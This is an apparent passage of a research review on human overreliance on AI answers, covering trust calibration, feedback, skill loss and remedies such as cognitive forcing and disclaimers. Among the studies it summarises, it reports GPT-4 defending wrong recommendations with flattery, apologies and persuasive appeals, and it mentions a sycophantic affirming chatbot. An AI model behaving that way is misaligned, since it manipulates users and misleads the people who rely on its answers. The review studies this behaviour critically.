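| Borrowed confidence | Still defends her view | Gives way | Only if the AI sounds surer when it is right |
| Good reasons | Depends on the argument | Keeps it if she can point to evidence | Yes |

Such an experiment would also need a group who had reached the same answer on their own. If they defended it just as hard, reliance on AI would not explain the defensiveness.

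The 1989 experiment comes closest to the private challenge, and its results favour reputation over consistency. Taking a position made people's thinking simpler only when they expected to answer to someone, and not when nobody would ask them about it (1.64, compared with 1.56 for those who wrote their thoughts first). But consistency may still play a part. Most participants were liberal, and among those with no audience, people who had already taken a position listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.75 for those who hadn't. So a private commitment did make people think of more points on what was usually their own side. A mark on an anonymous scale is also a much weaker commitment than a cold email to a colleague.

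Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the wish to look right and the wish to feel right work together. Participants who expected a discussion wrote simpler thoughts after taking a position, even though they had been told these thoughts would be confidential, so they were probably not just performing for others.

There is good evidence that people gain confidence from AI. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people answering film questions were surer of their answers when they had an AI to consult, even one that was nearly always wrong. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own judgment moves toward the confidence an AI displays, and can stay there after the AI is gone. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants made moral decisions after hearing a robotic voice they took for an AI. When the voice also gave a short philosophical justification, people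 felt their own answers were more logical and better justified. The paper interprets this as a real change of mind rather than a wish to fit in.

None of these studies challenged people afterwards, so it is still a guess that borrowed confidence makes them harder to persuade. It is plausible, because people in Jones and colleagues' experiments were less likely to give up a correct answer when they were more confident in it, though confidence made less difference for wrong answers. If Joan told the assistant about her quarrel with Peter, it may also have made her feel more in the right, as Cheng and colleagues found an affirming chatbot did.

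### When the challenger is wrong

Sticking with an AI's answer can look defensive to someone who disagrees, even when it is reasonable. Suppose Joan has taken a museum's opening date from an AI overview, and Ruth says it's wrong. If Ruth knows no more about such dates than Joan does, the overview is still more likely to be right, so Joan should stick with it unless Ruth can explain how she knows.

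The emails are a different matter. Suppose the assistant judges Peter's tone correctly 60% of the time, and Ruth, who has been to the same lunches, 80% of the time. Joan's own first reading, which was also right 80% of the time, agreed with Ruth's. Joan dropped it when she adopted the summary, but it is still evidence. If all three make their errors independently, and teasing and hostility were equally likely to begin with, then

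chance that the assistant is right = (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.024 / 0.28 ≈ 9%

People who have adopted an AI's answer can easily treat a challenge as one person's word against the machine's, and forget that they once agreed with the challenger. With Ruth's opinion alone, the figure would be 27%. In practice, Ruth's and Joan's errors would overlap because both like Peter, so the true figure would lie somewhere between the two figures.

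A colleague who never uses AI may also object to Joan's having asked an assistant at all, and the experiments by Reif and colleagues suggest that some people would hold this against her however good the answer was. If Ruth asks, "You got that from a chatbot?", Joan learns that Ruth thinks less of her but learns nothing about Peter. If Joan then defends the summary, she may really be responding to the insult.

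Giving way isn't always an improvement either. In the experiment with second opinions, a peer's disagreement made people rely less on the AI even when the AI was right. Someone who drops every AI answer when a friend disagrees is less defensive than Joan, but no better at judging when to rely on the AI.

### How to raise a challenge

According to self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele proposed in the 1980s, people resist unwelcome evidence partly to protect their sense of being good and capable. A challenge should therefore feel less threatening, and meet less resistance, after people think about something else they value in themselves. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) had people do this before reading evidence against their views on the death penalty. They found the evidence more convincing than people who had not done so.

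Studies of political questions since then have given the idea little support. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, 2022) brought together studies by separate research teams, which consistently found little effect across different versions of the exercise and outcomes ranging from policy attitudes to factual beliefs. These results may not apply to Joan, whose opinion of Peter isn't a matter of party loyalty, but they give Ruth little reason to expect much from praising Joan's budgets first.

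Asking Joan for her reasons might backfire, because people bolster a view by listing reasons for it. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) suggested a different question in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. They asked people to explain step by step how a policy they supported would work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions, which didn't happen when people only listed reasons for their view.

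Only half of this result has held up. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications, reported in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. People again admitted to understanding less than they had thought, but they kept their positions. If Ruth asks Joan to explain how the museum remark shows hostility, Joan may well notice that she can't and still believe that it does.

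Specific facts have worked better. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that when an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed, their belief fell substantially. The effect held when people knew that the AI was trying to persuade them, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. Belief fell more when the AI relied on factual argument, and rapport, stories and appeals to empathy didn't show the same link. This is a correlation, so the people who heard more facts may have differed in other ways. A colleague with the same facts may also achieve less, because nobody loses face by conceding a point to a machine.

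Ruth may have such a fact. If Peter sent her a message last month saying that her spreadsheet belonged in a museum, she can show it to Joan. It would be best to do this in private and before Joan speaks to their manager, because afterwards Joan would also have to take back what she told the manager.

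## Does experience teach people when to trust an AI?

People can learn from experience when to trust an AI only if they find out about its mistakes. Suppose Ruth shows Joan the old message about the museum, and Joan accepts that Peter was joking. Joan now knows that her assistant misjudged his tone once, but she will rarely have a colleague there to prove a mistake.

### How slowly errors come to light

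Jones and colleagues give several reasons why everyday feedback on AI advice is poor. It may come late, as with advice about money or diet, or be hard to interpret, since a rejected job application doesn't show that the AI's advice was bad. It never comes for many historical, political and personal questions. Joan's own reaction can also distort the feedback she gets. If Peter was joking and she answers coldly, he may become curt, and his next email will then seem to confirm the summary.

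Suppose the assistant is wrong in 9% of its answers, as Google's overviews were in Oumi's February test. If Joan learned the truth every time, she would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error within 32 answers. If she learned of only one error in ten, she would need 332 answers for the same chance. At three questions a day, that is almost four months instead of eleven days.

One error is too few to estimate the overall rate reliably. To see ten, she would need about 1,100 answers, or a year of use. If she also assumes that every uncorrected answer was right, she will conclude that the assistant is wrong 0.9% of the time. More use won't correct her estimate, because her count will still leave out nine errors in ten.

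Learning when to trust the assistant on one kind of question is even slower. Suppose Joan asks about tone 20 times a year, the assistant is wrong 40% of the time, and she again finds out about one error in ten. She then has a 44% chance of finding out about no errors that year.

### What people learn with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues tested how much feedback matters. Each student had five conversations with an AI. In the first four, the AI always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. The first two experiments also included a third group that got an even mix. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often students adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation, when the AI always disagreed with them.

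| Experiment | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| 2, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| 3, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The rates are lower in the third experiment because the last question was one that students had answered correctly and confidently, while in the first two it was one they were unsure about. In all three experiments, students relied less on the bad adviser only when they had feedback.

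Students who got no feedback still resisted some of the AI's errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But resisting an error didn't make them more careful later. A student who rejects a wrong answer and never learns that it was wrong has no reason to trust the AI less.

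Trust also started high, so students with feedback mainly learned to trust less. In the first experiment, students who disagreed with the bad adviser accepted its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In a later experiment where the AI was always right at first, acceptance started at 83% and rose to 90%, an increase that could be due to chance.

An adviser that is always wrong is unusually easy to identify, but nobody could learn from five conversations whether an assistant is wrong 9% or 18% of the time, even with perfect feedback. Feedback may also work better when people have a reason to care about it, as in Shaw and Nave's third study, which combined feedback with pay.

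### How people react to errors they can see

People can also overreact to a visible error. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people play an admissions officer and predict how past business students had ranked in their class. Before the paid round, some people saw 15 predictions by a statistical model, each followed by the student's true rank. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of the model's next ten predictions or their own.

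People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them more on average ($1.78 compared with $1.38). Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce how often people chose themselves.

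This experiment probably made people harsher on the model than they would be on a chat assistant in everyday use. A predicted rank is almost never exactly right, and the model was off by 23 percentile points on average, so people saw it miss repeatedly. By contrast, most of a chat assistant's answers look right. People also had to choose one source for all ten predictions, while Joan can follow her assistant on budgets and ignore it on tone.

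People reacted less strongly to errors by a generative AI tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

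Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who didn't mind risk, would have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on their group. Actual bids were lower in every group. They also changed too little, falling by only 22% between the first and last groups while the success rate fell by 44%. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and doubts about doing this well might explain the low bids. But if those doubts cut every bid by the same proportion, they wouldn't explain the small drop, because bids would still have fallen by 44%.

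Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones. The difference in bids was about a cent and could be due to chance. An AI that fails at something easy may fail where people don't expect it to, but participants didn't bid as if this made it riskier to use.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people described how their trust had changed after a chatbot invented something. Of these, 49% reported no change, 20% a small drop, and 31% a large one. One participant had become a bit suspicious but didn't use ChatGPT any less. People can reasonably keep their trust if they already expected such errors, and some of those who lost trust hadn't known that chatbots invent things.

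### When the advice gets worse for a while

An assistant's accuracy can also change after people have got used to it. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 131 people sorted 216 images into two categories. Two experiments used geometric shapes with hidden sorting rules, and the other two used real photographs and AI-generated fakes. Participants did the task alone in one session and with advice from a simulated AI in another. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks of images, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three, and returned to 90% for the rest.

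Peters and Scharlau measured performance with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two categories apart from a tendency to favour one answer. With real and fake photographs, a hit is calling a fake "fake", and a false alarm is calling a real photograph "fake". The measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2. Someone who calls every picture fake has equal hit and false alarm rates, so their d′ is 0.

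The average d′ was 0.95 when people worked alone and 1.83 with advice. For someone who favours neither answer, that corresponds to being right about 68% of the time alone and 82% with advice. With advice, d′ began at about 2.0, fell to about 1.3 or 1.4 while the advice was poor, and returned to 2.0 when the advice recovered. People did no better at the end than at the beginning, although Peters and Scharlau had expected them to improve with practice at spotting bad advice.

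The paper contradicts itself about what happened to people's trust. According to its abstract, trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse. According to its results section and conclusion, the opposite happened, although the positive estimate for trust in its table fits the abstract. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether people noticed the decline.

Half the participants had also received an instruction to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Peters and Scharlau compared each person's d′ with and without advice:

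| Change in d′ with advice | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All images | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| When the advice was right | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The sceptical group benefited slightly less from right advice. Wrong advice may also have harmed them slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance. The abstract's claim that the instruction worsened performance is too strong, because the overall difference is tiny and one of the four experiments showed a difference in the opposite direction. It is safer to conclude that the instruction, which left people to work out which answers to doubt, didn't help.

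### Four weeks of judging news with a chatbot

Experience with an AI might still improve a person's own judgment if the AI explains its answers. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this with news headlines and pictures, some real and some AI-generated. In each of three sessions over four weeks, people judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. Then they judged four new items without help. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67.

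Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, averaged over the three sessions. But accuracy on the new items afterwards was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Almost all of this drop came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

Both tests behind this decline came straight after people had used the chatbot, when they may have been tired or still expecting help, though MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline from before the study. Accuracy at the start of a session, two weeks after people had last used the chatbot, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or harder items could explain some of the decline. The firmer result is that people showed no sign of having learned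 to spot fakes.

Participants also had little chance to learn when the chatbot was wrong. Before the study, the researchers had removed the six of 55 items that it misjudged. Relying on it was therefore a good policy throughout the study, though doing so may have harmed people's own skill.

Of the 67 participants, 18 (27%) gave written answers that became more positive about what the AI had taught them. These people reportedly felt that they were improving while they got worse, but the reported decline is an average for all 67, so it doesn't show that these 18 got worse. The sorting of the answers also looks unreliable, because the paper quotes the same remark by one participant, about having been "fairly passive", as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

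Jones and colleagues provide clearer evidence that people misjudge how well they have done with AI. In their first experiment, students' confidence in their answer rose from 21% to 76% during the final conversation, but their accuracy was 51% before it and 47% after. Their accuracy did not improve, because the AI had argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

### Losing the means to notice errors

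Rani and colleagues also cite a 2025 endoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after they had used an AI tool. This is more worrying than the case of news headlines because the doctors were trained and the task was real. But a change in patients or workload could also have caused the decline, so researchers need to compare these doctors with others who never had the tool.

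People can also keep making the same mistakes as an AI after they stop using it, as Vicente and Matute found in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. In one of their experiments, people made fewer of these mistakes once they no longer had the AI's help, but still more than people who had never used it.

A warning may reduce this effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples of dark and light cells, and the AI was wrong about one type of sample. While they had the AI, people who had been warned that it could err misclassified 32% of these samples, and those without a warning misclassified 35%. In the second phase, the warned group misclassified 15% and the unwarned group 24%, compared with 6% for people who had worked without AI throughout. As in Peters and Scharlau's experiments, being told to expect errors did little while the advice was on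 the screen, but here it may have kept people from learning the AI's mistakes as if they were correct.

Joan needs her own reading to notice most of the assistant's errors. In the earlier example, the assistant judges Peter's tone correctly 60% of the time and Joan does so 80% of the time. The assistant makes 40 mistakes in every 100 remarks, and Joan disagrees with 32 of them. She is right in 73% of all their disagreements.

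Now suppose she lets the assistant judge tone for a year, and her own accuracy falls to 60%. She will disagree with only 24 of its 40 mistakes, and with 24 of its correct answers. When they disagree, she will be right only half the time, so she will have no good reason to prefer her own view. The assistant will seem to have improved, although its accuracy hasn't changed. If she responds by relying on it more, she will get even less practice.

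The year of lost practice is an assumption, and the news study suggests that some of the decline may disappear between sessions.

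## What helps people rely on AI answers only when they are right?

A remedy for overreliance should lead people to adopt fewer wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones. Someone who stopped believing anything an AI assistant said would avoid its mistakes but also lose the benefit of its correct answers.

How much extra underreliance is acceptable depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree. If that share is a, and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, then

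gain in right decisions = (1 − a) × fall in overreliance − a × rise in underreliance

Suppose a warning lowers Joan's overreliance by 18 percentage points and raises her underreliance by 14. In the earlier examples, the assistant was right in 27% of their disagreements about Peter's tone, and the search overview was right in 81% of those about museum dates. With the warning, she would make about nine more right decisions in every 100 disagreements about Peter's tone, but about eight fewer in every 100 about museum dates.

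### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an AI answer. Later studies of AI mostly take the idea from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

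When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% with cognitive forcing. Forcing also raised the share of correct choices from 8% to 27%. But people without AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Accuracy across all the meals was almost the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, these averages imply that forcing raised people's error rate on those meals from about 28% to 33%. This increase nearly cancelled the gain on the meals the AI got wrong. The three forcing designs didn't differ clearly, so the experiment doesn't show that the gain came from answering first.

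*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of answering before seeing an AI's prediction. Its 300 participants imagined working in a university support office and judged which students were likely to drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. The odds of ending up in agreement with a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high for people who answered first as for people who saw the prediction immediately. Those who answered first also agreed with the AI slightly more often overall, though that difference could be due to chance.

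In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's advice, which they did for about a quarter of the pairs. They made more mistakes on pairs the AI got right than they did when its advice was always shown. They may have made fewer mistakes on pairs it got wrong, but that difference could be due to chance. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

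Their last experiment fits this conclusion less well. The 86 participants answered first and saw the AI's advice only when it differed from their answer. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 84% of the time. But if they made the same mistake as the AI, they saw no advice and had no reason to look again. They ended up wrong on 38% of the pairs the AI got wrong, compared with 28% when the advice was visible from the start. On pairs the AI got right, they were wrong 4.3% of the time, compared with 6.0%. So their final answers matched the AI's more often whether it was right or wrong, much as in the student experiment.

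One reason for the different results may be how easily a person could see the AI's mistake. In the meal task, the AI erred by overlooking an ingredient with far more carbohydrates than anything else on the plate, which someone who looked first had a fair chance of spotting. A student's record that misleads an AI may well mislead a person too, and the AI's agreement then seems to confirm the person's error. Spillner and colleagues suggest instead that people became more open to the AI after putting effort into their own answer, but people might equally cling to an answer they had worked for. Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with an AI less often. The student experiment also had only four wrong predictions, so its result may depend on those four records.

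Joan formed her own view of Peter's emails before she saw the summary, and gave it up anyway. Having her own view let her notice the disagreement, but it didn't help her judge whether she or the summary was right.

People may also not tolerate cognitive forcing for long. Participants in the meal experiment rated it only slightly lower than immediate advice, but the more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. According to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, cognitive forcing most helped people already inclined to reason carefully. A researcher interviewed for the article expects consumers to abandon systems that require extra thought, though doctors and lawyers may accept them.

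### Help that depends on the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tried adding help only when a person's trust in the AI was unusually high or low. They tested people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. If someone's latest trust rating was below 5 out of 10, the AI's next answer came with an explanation supporting it. If the rating was above 8, the answer came with reasons it might be wrong, such as another illness that fitted the symptoms.

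Supporting explanations reduced inappropriate reliance (overreliance and underreliance combined) by up to 38% when people had little trust in the AI. Counter-arguments reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. Giving the same kind of explanation every time worked less well, and doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate diagnoses.

Some of the benefit may come from delay, because people who got a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. In a separate test, a forced 10-second pause after the AI's answer reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a message for 10 seconds before the answer to say that the AI was thinking made little difference.

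The method also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1. Overreliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%, and underreliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%. The program generated ten attempts at each question and showed a counter-argument only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer. A counter-argument therefore meant that the model's attempts had varied, which may have helped people tell which answers to doubt.

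These experiments had only 20 to 30 people in each group. Chat assistants don't ask users to rate their trust after every answer, and when the researchers tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour, the estimates were poor. High trust can also be justified. If an AI is nearly always right, most counter-arguments will cast doubt on correct answers.

### Disclaimers and warnings

A disclaimer is much easier to add. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two other aids in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers selected the advice so that about half of it was good.

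One group saw the advice alone. Another also saw a reminder to verify it, because the model might not know their full circumstances. A third group saw the advice with red and pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The last group saw the advice without the final answer and had to work out which answer it supported.

On the logic questions, the disclaimer lowered overreliance from 56% to 44% and underreliance from 34% to 29%. Highlighting lowered overreliance to 38% but raised underreliance to 48%, the same changes as in the example of Joan's warning. Leaving out the answer lowered overreliance to 37% and raised underreliance to 42%. Only the disclaimer clearly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. The evidence for this is modest, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the disclaimer had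 no effect, and testing three aids on two tasks made a chance result more likely.

None of the aids clearly improved the balance between overreliance and underreliance in the bean task. When the last step of the calculation was missing, many people ignored the advice instead of finishing the sum. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, overreliance fell from 85% to 57%, but underreliance rose from 9% to 33%.

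Each person in this experiment saw only four pieces of advice. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,223 people read a misleading AI-generated article. Warning them beforehand lowered their trust in AI-generated information but didn't clearly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A standard disclaimer had no effect. Correcting the misinformation afterwards reduced its influence, and combining the correction with the warning eliminated it.

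The correction explained what was wrong with the article. The warning, like the instruction to stay sceptical in Peters and Scharlau's experiments, left people to work out what was wrong themselves. A disclaimer helped with the logic questions, perhaps because people had all the information they needed to check the advice when reminded to. The experiments by Spearing and colleagues used a misleading article, so they don't show whether the warning would also make people dismiss accurate ones.

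### Checking against the source

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check AI answers. They asked 162 people to judge answers about details, such as where a study took place or what it found, from three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the AI's answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

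People took about 46 seconds per answer with the full article, 33 with the paragraphs and 25 with the explanation. Their overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81% respectively, differences that could be due to chance. But the groups made different mistakes. The published averages imply roughly these rates:

| What people could consult | Wrong answers they accepted | Right answers they rejected |
|---|---|---|
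| Full article | 26% | 9% |
| Matching paragraphs | 19% | 16% |
| AI-written explanation | 60% | 2% |

People usually check an answer to find errors, and those given the explanation missed more than half of them. But they rarely rejected correct answers, which might matter more than the errors the explanation hid if the AI is nearly always right.

The explanation was also a poor test of AI as a checker. Participants read that a different AI would assess whether the answer was correct. But the model that wrote the explanations had also written most of the answers, and it was told to justify whichever answer it was given. A model told to look for mistakes might have been more useful.

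For simple facts, such as a location, all three groups were about equally accurate, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with the explanation. Matching paragraphs are also likely not to show some of what the answer left out, because the software looks for text that resembles the answer.

Software can require people to check an AI's work, but they may click "approve" without checking it. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested CoSLR, a system that drafts reviews of scientific literature. It stops for a researcher to approve the search strategy, choose the papers and validate the final report. After using it for about 15 minutes, 22 of 63 participants (34.9%) said they had high trust in its summaries and reports without additional human checking.

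This result is weaker than it may seem because the figure comes from a questionnaire, and the study didn't measure whether these people approved any wrong reports or include a version without checkpoints for comparison. Still, people can pass each checkpoint with a single click. Islam and colleagues suggest making people open a cited source or confirm particular claims at the stages where an error would do the most harm.

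### Asking the AI to check itself

It is quicker to ask the assistant whether it is sure. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees did this. They used GPT-4 to recommend which of its clothing brands a fictitious company should invest in, and the researchers logged all 4,339 prompts.

When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics and arguments for it. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept its original conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. GPT-4 defended its suggestions this way even when they were wrong.

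The study shows how one older model responded to challenges, but not how many consultants would have reached a better answer without asking. GPT-4's persistence also contrasts with the sycophancy in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. An assistant's persistence is useful evidence only if the assistant stands firm more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose Joan's assistant stands firm on 80% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If Joan thought an answer had a 50% chance of being right, seeing the assistant stand firm should raise her estimate only to 53%.

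A 2024 Microsoft review of about 50 papers offers more support for having an AI criticize its own answers. It reports that self-critiques help reduce overreliance, as do first-person expressions of uncertainty and explanations written to help people verify an answer. Asking the model for weaknesses in its answer may work better than challenging the answer, which prompts the model to defend it. But a remedy must reduce overreliance without making people reject correct answers, as the highlighting experiment showed.

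The study of the consultants recommends checking facts outside the chat and using a separate AI to criticize the first one's answers. The separate AI has no earlier answer to defend, but it may still make the same mistake.

### How the remedies compare

The first figure in each pair below is for the comparison group. The experiments define the two errors slightly differently, so the table shows the direction of each change more reliably than it shows which remedy works best.

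| Remedy | Overreliance | Underreliance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing, meals | 64% → 48% | about 28% → 33% | Buçinca and colleagues |
| Answering first, student records | Odds 1.6 times as high | Not reported separately | Spillner and colleagues |
| Advice on request, faces | Possibly lower | Higher | Kokje and colleagues |
| Answering first, advice only after disagreement, faces | 28% → 38% | 6.0% → 4.3% | Kokje and colleagues |
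| Explanations fitted to trust, language model | 56% → 42% at high trust | 65% → 44% at low trust | Srinivasan and Thomason |
| Disclaimer, logic questions | 56% → 44% | 34% → 29% | Bo and colleagues |
| Highlighting, logic questions | 56% → 38% | 34% → 48% | Bo and colleagues |
| Final answer left out, logic questions | 56% → 37% | 34% → 42% | Bo and colleagues |
| Advance warning, misleading article | No clear change | Not tested | Spearing and colleagues |
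| Matching paragraphs instead of full article | 26% → 19% | 9% → 16% | Irons and colleagues |
| AI explanation instead of full article | 26% → 60% | 9% → 2% | Irons and colleagues |

Only the disclaimer and the explanations adjusted to people's trust in the AI reduced both errors: following the AI when it was wrong and rejecting it when it was right. Neither result is firmly established, because the disclaimer reduced both errors on only one of two tasks and the explanations were tested on small groups. Most of the other remedies made people follow the AI less, or more, whether it was right or wrong.

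Combining pay with feedback also worked well by both measures in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but people rarely get either when they answer everyday questions. Showing people the AI's confidence can also help, if the AI is more confident when it is right.

### Habits for reading AI summaries

The best-supported habit is to compare the claims that matter with the original, and to read the whole original if the summary covers many points. The experiment with the animal articles supports this directly, at least compared with reading an AI's explanation. The police-report experiment is also consistent with it, because actively looking for errors largely protected people's memories. But these experiments tested factual claims, and rereading forty emails may not settle what Peter meant.

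Moderate evidence supports checking AI answers outside the chat. It comes from the experience of the consultants and of the people who questioned a chatbot's survival advice but ended up accepting it. Neither study compared people who checked elsewhere with people who didn't. For Joan, checking would mean phoning Peter.

Evidence is mixed on whether forming a view first prevents mistakes. It is still worth doing with material one can read quickly, because people who haven't formed a view can't notice that the AI disagrees with them. In the shopping experiment, AI summaries also influenced people less when the summaries came after the reviews. Joan could write down her view and her reason for it, so that she can later check whether the reason depends on information the assistant didn't have.

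Asking for the other side of the case is promising but less well tested. Joan could ask what in the emails suggests that Peter was joking when she feels sure the summary is right, or which emails support the summary when she is about to dismiss it. In the experiments, software chose when to show such arguments, so it is unclear whether people would remember to ask for them at the right moments. Imagining having to explain the decision to someone may also help. Students made fewer errors when they were told in advance that they would be held accountable, but the same was not clearly true of pilots.

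Resolving to be sceptical in general has the weakest support, because people can trust AI less and still be misled by a particular answer. Judging by the arithmetic of disagreement, Joan would do better to choose in advance which kinds of answer to check, though no experiment here tested this. For example, she could always check what a colleague meant before acting on an AI summary, but usually accept an AI's answer about when a museum opened.
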